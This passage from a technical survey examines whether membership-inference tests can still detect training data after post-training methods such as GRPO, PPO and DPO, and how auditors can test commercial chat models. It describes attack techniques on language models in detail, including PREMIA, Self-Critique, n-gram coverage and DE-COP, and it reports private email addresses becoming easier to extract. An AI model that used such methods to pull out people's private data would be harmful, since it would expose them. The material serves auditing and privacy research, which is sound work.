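The experimental evidence for clipping is stronger than the theory. Wang and colleagues separately applied RAFT, GRPO and RAFT++, which adds the probability ratio and the clip to RAFT, to the same contaminated Qwen model. They then removed the clip from GRPO and RAFT++ but kept the ratio.

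| Training after contamination | Clipping | AUC of loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.755 | |
| RAFT | No | 0.775 | +0.020 |
| RAFT++ | Yes | 0.576 | −0.179 |
| RAFT++ | No | 0.744 | −0.011 |
| GRPO | Yes | 0.613 | −0.142 |
| GRPO | No | 0.733 | −0.022 |

The standard error of an average over these six benchmarks is roughly 0.03, so the three changes without clipping are within the noise and the two with clipping are well outside it.

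The runs being compared may differ in length, because each lasted 64 steps "or the step before the model collapses" and Wang and colleagues do not list which ones stopped early. Clipping is meant to keep training stable, so the runs without it were the most likely to collapse. If they stopped early, the signal had less time to fade. This doubt does not apply to RAFT, which Wang and colleagues also ran for 156 steps. The loss score's AUC was then still 0.734, compared with 0.508 after the same number of GRPO steps. LiRA fell from 0.891 to 0.820 in that RAFT run, mainly because of a sudden drop on one benchmark, and did not fall in Llama.

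Clipping may hide signs of training data by lowering entropy. Like Jin and colleagues, Wang and colleagues saw entropy fall under GRPO, and they suggest in an appendix that this causes the concealment. If a model comes to assign a probability near 1 to every answer it writes, it can't assign a much higher one on questions from its training data. If this explanation is right, a developer who used GRPO but kept entropy high might hide much less of the evidence.

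SFT alone can also make this kind of score a weak sign of membership. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues started with four models that could already write long chains of reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They ran seven passes of SFT on the member questions and answers, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's benchmark average rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet the loss score reached an AUC of only 0.626 for that model and between 0.552 and 0.602 for the other three. The models' confidence had risen about as much on non-member questions as on member questions, so a high confidence score could mean either that a model had trained on a question or that it had become better at similar ones.

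### Code that a model memorised before RLHF

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, tested whether a model still reproduces its fine-tuning data after RLHF. They used Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, to fill in missing pieces of Python code. A larger Gemini model wrote their test data, 6,554 short programs for an invented cryptography library, so the code could not have been in the pretraining corpus.

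To test an example, they gave the model the code around the missing piece and had it choose the most probable token at each step, for up to 64 tokens. The example counted as memorised if two conditions held:

- The completion differed from the original by an edit distance of at most 10% of the length.
- A control model that had not trained on the test data failed to come that close.

They excluded originals shorter than 10 tokens and those that closely resembled the surrounding code. The control model matters because a competent programmer or model can often guess the next line.

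Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 18 passes over the programs, then trained it with reinforcement learning on other code. The reward came from a small model trained to prefer the real continuation of a program to a piece of another program. As in RLHF, the reward was learned from preferences, but Pappu and colleagues constructed the preferences instead of collecting them from people. They used a variant of REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than PPO, with a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model, and they describe no clipping.

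After fine-tuning, the model had memorised 319 of the ordinary code examples. Slightly less than half of these (43% to 47%) remained memorised after reinforcement learning, with little difference between three strengths of KL penalty. However, Pappu and colleagues write in their abstract that memorised examples survive "in the majority of cases", and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, says this happens "with high frequency".

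The penalty made a large difference in a second test, on invented file paths containing people's names. There were 100 such paths, and each appeared in about 15 programs. Pappu and colleagues also report how often each model filled in a single line correctly on a standard programming benchmark, which puts the results in context:

| KL coefficient | File paths reproduced | Benchmark lines correct |
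|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.8% | 50.7% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 51.9% |
| 0.1 | 46.8% | 43.1% |
| 0.005 | 12.6% | 21.7% |

Most of the memorised paths survived with the two stronger penalties. With the weakest penalty, most of them disappeared, but the model also lost more than half of its accuracy on ordinary code. A model this much worse at its task could fail to reproduce a path for many reasons, so the 12.6% is poor evidence that RLHF selectively removes memorised text.

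Even the strongest penalty left fewer than half of the ordinary examples memorised. This is surprising, but the reinforcement learning prompts did not include the memorised programs, so the penalty protected them only indirectly. Reproduction is also a fragile measure. Suppose the model gives the memorised token a probability of 0.51 and another token 0.49, and training swaps the two probabilities. The model now writes the other token, and everything after it may differ, even though the log-probability of the memorised token has fallen by only 0.04.

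### Data that only the reward model or reinforcement learning used

Pappu and colleagues also tested using the programs only in the later stages, without fine-tuning on them. They trained the reward model on the full programs, then used the programs with pieces removed as prompts for reinforcement learning. The final model memorised 0.9% of the ordinary examples and reproduced none of the file paths, compared with 17.6% and 50% for a model fine-tuned directly on the programs.

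The reward gives the model little information about the exact text that the reward model scored highly. When Pappu and colleagues weakened the KL penalty so that the model could optimise the reward more freely, it answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that begins a Python comment, instead of recovering the missing text. This was probably because comments were common among the preferred completions. They then trained a reward model only on the file paths and again used a weak penalty, but still found no clear case of memorisation.

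The researchers also tested whether the model had memorised the reinforcement learning prompts. They gave it 50 tokens of a prompt and compared its continuation with the next 50. Fewer than 0.5% of prompts counted as memorised after about 70 passes over the data, even with the weakest penalty. The rate stayed below 1% when they used the larger Gemini Pro and other datasets, including one of ordinary instructions.

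Models can reproduce their reinforcement learning data, though they rarely do. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that a Qwen 2.5 model trained with PPO reproduced some of its reinforcement learning questions word for word. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LaRA* that likelihood may also be a poor sign of whether a text was in this data, because the reward applies to whole answers and not to the likelihood of each token.

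Skipping the reward model removed most of this protection. Pappu and colleagues trained two Gemma models with IPO, a relative of DPO that learns directly from preference data. The models memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the ordinary examples, about the same share as after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0.6% of the file paths. The comparison with RLHF is not exact because the base models were different, but the choice of model alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.9% with RLHF and nearly 20% with IPO.

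### Why the two experiments do not conflict

Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning hides contamination, while Pappu and colleagues found that a good deal of memorised text survives RLHF. Both can be right, partly because a model can keep everything it memorised while an AUC falls to chance. Suppose GRPO lowers the average loss on a model's own answers from 0.20 to 0.15 for member questions and from 0.30 to 0.15 for non-members. The model is now more confident on members than before, but the loss no longer distinguishes them from non-members. Wang and colleagues measured this kind of difference, averaged over every member. Pappu and colleagues tested only examples that the model had memorised well enough to reproduce, to see whether it could still reproduce them after RLHF.

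Neither study reports the likelihood of the original training text. Wang and colleagues scored answers that the contaminated model wrote after training, not the QwQ answers it was trained on. The QwQ answers might still have stood out clearly by likelihood after 156 steps of GRPO. Pappu and colleagues compared the model's most probable completion with the original text but did not report how probable the original was.

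The algorithms also differ in whether they use clipping, which Wang and colleagues consider decisive. If clipping causes the concealment, the REINFORCE variant without clipping that Pappu and colleagues used should cause less of it, which is at least consistent with what they saw. Nobody seems to have run both measurements on the same model. Only Pappu and colleagues tested RLHF in the strict sense, using a reward model fitted to preferences. Wang and colleagues rewarded correct answers, so their experiment tests RLVR.

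Neither experiment started with pretraining documents. In both, the members entered during fine-tuning, and the model trained on them 15 times or more.

### Reinforcement learning and older memories

Text from pretraining can become easier to extract after reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of an energy company's emails. They removed addresses guessable from the person's name and kept 200. They then trained the models with GRPO on 1,052 questions about facts such as people's dates of birth. None of the questions involved email addresses.

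| Model | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% |

An address counted as recovered if it appeared in any of several attempts. In the training run that Zhang and Mireshghallah plot, recovery of 100 invented addresses stayed at zero, so the models did not just become more willing to guess. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused equally often before and after training. The table uses the best checkpoint from each run, which probably exaggerates the typical increase, but recovery increased in all three models.

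Zhang and Mireshghallah used GRPO with clipping and no KL penalty, so their result suggests that clipping does not always erase what a model has memorised. The reward favoured recalling obscure facts, and the benefit seems to have spread to obscure addresses. But extraction and likelihood are different measures, and Zhang and Mireshghallah did not test whether the gap in likelihood between training texts and other texts widened.

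### Ordinary documents through a full course of post-training

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, come closest to the experiment a copyright owner would want. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B in its original order, but replaced a small part of the data with documents they had chosen, mainly from arXiv, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They first matched documents of similar length, source and difficulty into 7,814 pairs, then randomly chose which document in each pair to insert. The model that OLMo's developers had already released served as a control, since it had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

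For 4,832 of the pairs, the model had not seen the document before and trained on it only once. This raised the document's log-likelihood by an average of 0.022 per token, relative to its partner and to the twin. Comparing each document's likelihood in the two models gave an AUC of 0.767, while scores that used only the trained model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. Even the comparison with the twin identified only 3.8% of members at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members.

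The partners were essential because training on arXiv papers also raised the likelihood, by 0.042 per token, of other arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues had never inserted. This is more than the 0.023 that an inserted paper gained over its partner.

Banaei and colleagues then put both models through OLMo 2's official post-training, which consists of SFT, DPO and two stages of RLVR, with the same data, order and random seeds. They scored the documents as plain text, without a chat template. At the step that matches the released chat model, 89% of the average likelihood effect remained. The AUC kept 74% of its advantage over chance, which puts it at about 0.70.

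The AUC fell more than the likelihood gap did, which suggests that post-training also made the scores more spread out. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, their spread grew by about a quarter. This resembles the noise case in the theory of KL-penalised training, where the trace of the training data stays in the model but other changes make it harder to detect.

Continued mid-training weakened the trace far more than post-training did. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of mid-training. Timing may explain part of the difference, because a trace that remains at the end of mid-training could be more durable than a fresh one.

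The 89% comes from a single small model and from an analysis that Banaei and colleagues added after settling on their original plan. The AUC also depends on a twin model that went through identical post-training, which no outside auditor would have. For someone with only the chat model, the scores were already close to chance before post-training, so it could not weaken them much further. And because OLMo 2's preference training used DPO, the experiment does not show how PPO with a reward model would have affected scores for the same documents.

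## Detecting the data used in alignment itself

In a large training run, post-training data leaves only a faint trace, even though a chat model trains on it last. For much of this data, the likelihood of the text is also the wrong thing to measure, because only SFT trains the model to imitate a given response.

For their benchmark *WildTrace*, Zhang and colleagues post-trained OLMo 3 7B on 2.15 million SFT examples, 260,000 DPO preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement learning prompts. At each stage they held back 250 examples in each of four subjects (mathematics, coding, instruction following and general questions) and compared them with 250 examples from the training data. Even the best of nine blind classifiers averaged 0.52 to 0.53, so the two groups were well matched. The table gives AUCs averaged over the four subjects.

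| Score | SFT data | DPO data | Reinforcement learning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.540 | 0.498 | 0.505 |
| Zlib | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.503 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.580 | 0.516 | 0.491 |

Min-K%++ was the best of 12 methods, with an overall average AUC of 0.529. The standard error of each figure in the table is about 0.013, so only the SFT data shows a clear signal. The highest AUC for Min-K%++ was 0.618, on general questions from the SFT data. On those questions, it correctly flagged 25% of members at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members.

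### Responses that the model imitates

Zhang and colleagues suggest that SFT data is easier to detect because SFT directly raises the likelihood of the response. This is plausible, but their SFT run also made two passes over the data, compared with one for the DPO run, and used a learning rate 80 times as high. More and larger updates would make training data easier to detect under almost any objective.

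Their scoring may also slightly understate the SFT signal, because they scored the question and the response together, while SFT normally computes the loss only on the response. Including the question adds variation between texts but little or no evidence of membership.

Smaller experiments give much higher figures. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the OLMo 3 base model on only 10,000 SFT examples for five passes, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.80. With 100,000 examples, the average fell to 0.50, even though the training data still included every member in the test.

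One reason is that small experiments usually repeat their data more often. But the AUC also fell when the researchers changed only the size of the dataset, so repetition isn't the only reason. In a larger run, each example competes with many more, and many more updates follow its last appearance. If each update uses 32 examples, about 160 updates follow a typical example's last appearance in the 10,000-example run, compared with about 34,000 in the full run. The AUCs above 0.9 that Lu and colleagues found after fine-tuning on small datasets are therefore a poor guide to what an auditor would find in a commercial chat model.

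Comparing a model's scores with another model's can recover some of the lost signal. At 100,000 examples, subtracting the base model's Min-K% score raised the average AUC from 0.50 to 0.73. Base models from the Qwen and Llama families worked about as well as the model's own base. Differences in how predictable the texts were had hidden the trace of training. In the full run, the same kind of comparison raised the average AUC by at most 0.02, which suggests that the trace itself had become very small.

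### How a preferred response can become less likely

DPO trains on a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. It first measures how much more the model has come to favour the preferred response since training began:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

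The larger $h$ is, the lower the loss, even if both responses have become less likely. Here is an invented example with $\beta=0.1$, using the log-probability of each whole response:

| | Preferred | Rejected | $h$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −110 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | −90 | −120 | 20 | 0.127 |
| Both fall | −110 | −140 | 20 | 0.127 |

DPO treats the last two outcomes as equally good, but they have opposite effects on a membership test. If the preferred response has 100 tokens, its loss score rises by 0.10 in one case and falls by 0.10 in the other.

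This often happens in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that it can occur even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose. They attribute the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar representations in the model, so that lowering the probability of one response, such as "Never", also lowers the probability of the other.

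*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a small DPO update raises a response's likelihood if the response wins its comparisons more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if the response wins less often. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons would therefore become less likely if the model predicted it would win 80%.

An auditor who treats high likelihood as a sign of membership could thus have the relationship backwards. But non-members share much of the fall in likelihood. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO also sharply lowered the likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses on test pairs. A fall shared by members and non-members need not affect detection.

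### DPO and PPO on the same preference data

A better score for preference data measures what DPO changes. In the attack that Feng and colleagues call PREMIA, the auditor divides each response's probability in the trained model by its probability in a reference model, usually the SFT model from which training began. The score for a pair is the ratio for the preferred response minus the ratio for the rejected one:

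$$\Delta\rho=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Feng and colleagues applied DPO and PPO separately to models from the GPT-2, Gemma, Mistral and OpenLLaMA families. One dataset paired answers from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more votes was the preferred one. The other paired continuations of film reviews from IMDB, where the more positive one was preferred. These are the AUCs for detecting whole pairs in four of the models:

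| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 0.907 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

On Stack Exchange, DPO made the training pairs easy to identify, while PPO left them almost undetectable. Plain likelihood would have missed most of the DPO signal. For the preferred responses alone, perplexity had an AUC of 0.575 on Mistral-7B after DPO, compared with 0.803 for the probability ratio. The attack still worked when Feng and colleagues used an OpenLLaMA model of a different size as the reference, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 for pairs.

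This is probably because only DPO trains the final model directly on the preference pairs, so the model can reduce its loss by memorising which response was preferred. Pappu and colleagues found the same pattern for code.

On IMDB, the larger models could learn the task with little memorisation. Mistral-7B could tell preferred from rejected reviews more than 90% of the time after training on a fifth of the data, because positive language is easy to recognise. This skill works equally well on unseen pairs, so it doesn't help an auditor identify which pairs were used in training.

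Feng and colleagues also argue formally that DPO leaks more, but their argument ignores the KL penalty and assumes that both methods reach their global optimum. It supports the direction of the difference better than its size. Part of the measured gap may come from the training settings, since DPO's learning rate was about nine times PPO's. Still, the PPO version of Mistral-7B earned a higher average reward than the DPO version on Stack Exchange, so PPO's low AUC is not simply due to a failure to learn the task.

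### Improving the test for preference pairs

When both responses lose probability, raw probability ratios can score a non-member pair above a member pair. In the last row of the DPO example, the preferred response's ratio is $e^{-10}$ and the rejected response's is $e^{-30}$, so $\Delta\rho$ is about 0.00005. If the responses in a non-member pair lose only 5 and 6 units of log-probability, $\Delta\rho$ is about 0.004, which is higher even though training separated the member's responses by 20 units and the non-member's by only 1.

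Taking logarithms before subtracting fixes this. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) does this, averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens of each response so that long responses do not dominate. Its test sets also avoid an obvious source of bias because members and non-members come from the same pool of pairs. The members are those that the training run happened to sample during 100 updates, and the non-members are those it did not sample.

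Even when both responses are public, which one a particular person preferred may be private, and some attackers may want to learn only that. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) tests whether an attacker can guess the preferred response from how much DPO raised each response's likelihood. It compares these guesses with those from a model that never trained on the preferences, because a model can often predict which answer people would like without that training.

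Developers can reduce the leak, but standard defenses are not always enough. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) repeats the PREMIA attack on DPO models trained on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Differentially private fine-tuning, which limits how much any one example can influence the model, did not adequately protect against the attack. Training on synthetic preference data brought the attack's AUC close to that of random guessing.

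All of these scores compare the chat model with a model from before preference training. They measure how much training shifted the model on a pair, but not how much the model would have shifted on that pair if the developer had left it out. LiRA's reference models can supply the missing comparison. *Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) introduces LiRA-J, a version designed for preference data, and uses it to compare the most common post-training methods across several datasets and model families. The paper finds privacy risks in preference-based training and examines how they depend on regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting).

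Regularisation could make a large difference. For classifiers, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* finds that standard measures against overfitting remove much of LiRA's apparent advantage without making the model less useful. LiRA still ranked examples meaningfully, but its most confident identifications were unstable. If LiRA-J behaves the same way, it would suit a developer checking its own pipeline better than a claimant trying to prove that a particular pair was in the data.

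The near-chance results for DPO data in *WildTrace* are compatible with the high AUCs for PREMIA. DPO trains on the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses, but Zhang and colleagues scored only the prompt and the preferred response. OLMo-Detect's AUC of 0.50 for preference data also came from general-purpose scores. However, the *WildTrace* model was trained for one pass over 260,000 pairs, whereas Feng and colleagues trained for three passes over 80,000 Stack Exchange examples. A score that compares the two responses would probably do better than 0.516 on *WildTrace*, but there is no reason to expect 0.93.

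### Answers that the model writes itself

In RLVR, the model trains on its own attempts, so an auditor often has only the prompt. *WildTrace* scores the likelihood of the prompt for this stage, but reinforcement learning does not train the model to predict prompts, so theory would predict near-chance results.

In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence in the model's behaviour instead. They built RL-MIA, a benchmark in which they added some test questions to the reinforcement learning data and kept comparable ones out. The questions came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two sets of logic puzzles, Knights & Knaves and SAT (satisfiability problems).

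Their detection method, Self-Critique, relies on reinforcement learning's tendency to narrow a model's answers to one rewarded line of reasoning. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the question, always choosing its most probable token.
2. The auditor shows the model this answer and asks for a different line of reasoning.
3. The auditor compares the entropy at each token of the two answers.

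If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two sequences of entropies, with zeros added to the shorter one so that the lengths match, the score is

$$s(x)=\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\text{length of shorter answer}}{\text{length of longer answer}}$$

Cosine similarity is close to 1 when the model is certain and uncertain at the same points in both answers. Two answers of 300 and 400 tokens with a similarity of 0.8 would score 0.6 (0.8 × 300/400). A high score suggests that the model could not depart from its usual way of answering even when asked to, which Tao and colleagues treat as a sign that it trained on the question.

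They adapted the older scores to use the model's own answers as well. These are the AUCs, averaged over the four sets of questions:

| Model | Perplexity | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Self-Critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The test sets are small, with 30 questions in each AIME set and 100 in each logic set. The standard error of each average is about 0.04, so Self-Critique did better than guessing, while the likelihood scores are mostly indistinguishable from it. The result also held under other algorithms. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, Self-Critique had an AUC of 0.62 after both PPO and DPO, while perplexity had 0.56 after PPO and 0.45 after DPO.

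The main experiments by Tao and colleagues do not support their claim that reinforcement learning "erases the very signals" that likelihood-based detectors need. They added the questions during reinforcement learning, which did not directly train the model to make them more likely, so the newly written logic puzzles had left no earlier trace to erase. A weak likelihood signal for reinforcement learning data is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning weakens the signal for pretraining data.

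Exposure to a text in pretraining can make it harder to detect whether later training used it too. Tao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with PPO on half of the test questions from GSM8K, many of which were probably already in its pretraining data. In detecting which questions PPO had used, Self-Critique had an AUC of only 0.59 across all the questions, but 0.88 on the tenth with the weakest likelihood evidence of earlier exposure, compared with 0.54 on a random tenth. If a model has already learned a question well, it may keep giving the same solution whether or not reinforcement learning used that question.

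An auditor who has the model from just before reinforcement learning can directly measure how its behaviour changed. DIBA, the method introduced in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), combines how much more often the model now solves a problem with how far the probabilities of its answers have moved. It had an AUC of about 0.8, and likelihood-based scores did consistently worse.

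That figure is close to a best case, because the auditor also had labelled examples from the same source as the training data. Liu and colleagues still reached AUCs above 0.7 when they used carefully chosen public data instead. The method works less well on prompts that the model could already solve. In GRPO, if all eight answers to a prompt are correct, each has an advantage of zero, so the prompt provides no reward signal and can leave almost no trace in the model even though it was in the dataset.

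This does not explain the poor results on *WildTrace*, because Zhang and colleagues chose as members only prompts that had produced a non-zero advantage. They also tried Self-Critique, which averaged 0.502 on the reinforcement learning data. The reason may be how often the model trained on each prompt. Tao and colleagues used each added question two to four times, in some cases within a dataset of only 500 or 1,000 examples. The *WildTrace* run lasted 450 steps with a batch size of 64, so it covered at most 28,800 of its 170,000 prompts, and the model probably trained on a typical member only once. Self-Critique may be able to detect questions that a developer has used repeatedly, but not an ordinary prompt in a large run.

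### Whether later training hides earlier alignment data

*WildTrace* includes all three stages, but it cannot show whether DPO or reinforcement learning makes the SFT data harder to detect, because Zhang and colleagues scored each stage's data only on the model produced by that stage. The AUC for Min-K%++ is 0.580 for SFT data, 0.516 for DPO data and 0.491 for reinforcement learning data. This decline is not evidence that the trace of the SFT data fades, since the three figures come from different sets of texts, and each stage uses its texts differently in training.

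Scoring the SFT examples on the final *WildTrace* model would not solve the problem. The DPO run started from OLMo's released SFT model, and the reinforcement learning run started from OLMo's released DPO model. The released SFT model presumably trained on the whole SFT dataset, including the 1,000 examples that Zhang and colleagues kept out of their own SFT run. Those examples would therefore be members for the two later models, though not for the *WildTrace* SFT model.

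A valid test would train one model through every stage, hold out the same examples throughout, and score the original SFT responses after each stage. Neither Wang and colleagues' GRPO experiments nor OLMo-Detect did this.

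## Membership tests on commercial chat models

An outsider who tests a commercial chat model usually cannot compute the likelihood of a text. The company may withhold the probabilities of text that users supply, and the model may respond to half a page of a novel with a comment or a refusal instead of continuing it. Post-training may also have changed the model's probabilities, as in the open models described so far. Withholding probabilities is a product decision that does not affect what the model has retained, so a failed test on a commercial model is by itself weak evidence about the effect of RLHF.

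### What the interfaces return

OpenAI's chat completion interface returns log-probabilities only for output tokens, according to its late-2026 reference page, *Create chat completion*. Developers can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though some models, particularly newer reasoning models, may not support every option. The loss score and Min-K% need the log-probabilities of a text in the prompt, and the page lists no setting that returns them. Yi and Li (2026) report in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* that scores based on token probabilities do not work on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5-Chat.

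If a model's API returns probabilities for the 20 most likely next tokens, an auditor can recover part of a text's likelihood. The auditor sends the beginning of the text, requests one more token, looks for the actual next token among the 20, and repeats this for every position, so a 200-token passage takes about 200 requests. If the actual token is not among the 20, the auditor learns only that its probability was low, and Min-K% averages over exactly these improbable tokens. Min-K%++ needs the whole distribution, so the top 20 are not enough.

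These partial probabilities can still help. Yi and Li ran their own text-only test on GPT-4.1 mini and got an AUC of 0.853, which rose to 0.937 when they added the log-probabilities of the generated tokens. Their test set separates members from non-members by date, so both figures are probably too high, but the difference suggests that the log-probabilities contain useful evidence that text-only access leaves out.

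The chat format causes a separate problem. Chat models do not continue a text by default, so Yi and Li had to instruct the commercial models to return only the next word. A model's answer then depends partly on how it responds to that instruction, and can differ from how it would continue the passage.

### Min-K% on an early OpenAI model

Token probabilities worked as a membership test on at least one commercial instruction-following model. Shi and colleagues, who introduced Min-K%, applied it to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. They do not say how OpenAI trained the model, so their result may not be about RLHF.

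The members were 50 books that earlier research had found ChatGPT had memorised, and the non-members were 50 books first published in 2023. With 100 excerpts of 512 words from each book, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.88 and perplexity had an AUC of 0.84.

The researchers chose members that a related model had memorised, which made them easy cases. The members were also all older than the non-members, which raises the same problem as the temporal splits of Wikipedia. The researchers did not test the corresponding base model, so the 0.88 does not show whether instruction training weakened the signal.

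Shi and colleagues then used the threshold that worked best on these books to test 100 others from Books3, a collection of copyrighted books. In nearly 90% of them, the test flagged more than half of the excerpts. But they had set the threshold using non-members from 2023, so they did not know how often it would flag an older book that the model had never trained on.

OpenAI has since closed this route. It served text-davinci-003 through its Completions interface, which continued plain text without a chat format. In 2023, OpenAI labelled that interface "legacy" and said it did not plan to release new models on it publicly. It withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for three later completion models, including gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the direct replacement for text-davinci-003.

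### Comparing generated text with the original

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, test for membership using only the text a model generates. Their n-gram coverage attack has four steps:

1. Show the model the first half of the text and, for most kinds of text, ask it to continue.
2. Sample many continuations, each no longer than the missing half.
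3. Measure how much of the missing half appears in each continuation.
4. Keep the highest of these scores and call the text a member if it passes a threshold.

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. If $s$ is the missing half and $o$ is one of the model's continuations, the coverage is

$$\text{Cov}_L(o,s)=\frac{\text{words of } s \text{ inside a run of at least } L \text{ words that also occurs in } o}{\text{words in } s}$$

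Suppose a text begins "The ferry left Oban at dawn" and continues "and reached the island just before the first rain fell". The second part has ten words. With $L=3$, three invented continuations would score as follows:

| Continuation | Shared runs of three or more words | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| carrying tourists who hoped to see the island before dark | None | 0 |
| and reached the island an hour later than planned today | "and reached the island" | 0.4 |
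| and reached the island just as the first rain fell | "and reached the island just", "the first rain fell" | 0.9 |

The text's score is 0.9. The phrase "the island" in the top row does not count because it is only two words long. Hallinan and colleagues keep the maximum because a model is unlikely to reproduce an unseen text accurately by luck. That reasoning is weaker for formulaic text, such as a standard legal notice, which a model could complete correctly without having trained on that copy.

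The test used 50 sampled continuations for most texts and 100 for book excerpts. More samples improved the results, as did a sampling temperature near 1, which keeps some variety in the output. Post-training could weaken the test directly by reducing this variety. If a chat model concentrates its probability on a few continuations, as Yang and colleagues found, later samples may add little to the first few.

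The attack worked well on famous books but less well on the original WikiMIA. On book excerpts from the same collection that Shi and colleagues used, coverage had an AUC of 0.84 for two GPT-3.5 Turbo models and 0.91 for GPT-3.5 Instruct. On WikiMIA, the AUCs for these models were 0.62 to 0.64.

Both test sets use older texts as members. For a fairer estimate, Hallinan and colleagues also tried the attack on the Pythia base models, with members and non-members from the same dataset, the Pile. The AUC for coverage was 0.53 or 0.54 at every model size, and the AUC for the loss score was 0.54 to 0.56. With 900 texts in each group, the standard error is about 0.014, so there may be a small signal, but it is far too weak to support a claim that a particular article was in the training data.

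### Asking the model to recognise a passage

DE-COP, an earlier test by André Duarte and co-authors, checks whether a model can recognise a passage rather than reproduce it. The auditor has another model write three paraphrases of the passage, then asks the tested model a multiple-choice question in which it must pick the original from the four versions. The auditor repeats the question 24 times, once for each order of the options, so that a preference for option A does not distort the result. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, and a model that does much better may have trained on the passage.

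DE-COP asks a model to pick the original passage from a set that also contains three machine-written paraphrases. A model that refuses to write out a copyrighted page may still answer this multiple-choice question, so DE-COP avoids one effect of safety training. But it works only if the model can use its memory of a text to answer a question about it. The model may also recognize the original by its human author's style, so the auditor has to compare the result with results for passages that the model cannot have trained on.

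Hallinan and colleagues ran DE-COP and n-gram coverage on the same texts. On the books, DE-COP matched n-gram coverage for the GPT-3.5 Turbo models, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.85, but its AUC was only 0.68 for GPT-3.5 Instruct. On the three Wikipedia test sets, its AUCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.56. It also took 2.6 times as long as n-gram coverage in one set of experiments on LLaMA.

One suggested explanation for DE-COP's failure on weaker models is that they answer questions unreliably. This does not explain its results on GPT-4o, which answers multiple-choice questions well. DE-COP's AUCs for that model were 0.50 and 0.51 on the two Wikipedia sets tested. The kind of text is a more likely explanation. Passages from a famous novel can appear many times in a training corpus, and a model may need that much repetition to tell the original from a close paraphrase.

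### Estimating the missing probabilities by sampling

An auditor can also ask the model for the next word many times and count how often it gives the right one. Yi and Li do this at every position in a passage, always supplying the true preceding words. In the n-gram attack, by contrast, one early departure from the original can change the rest of the continuation.

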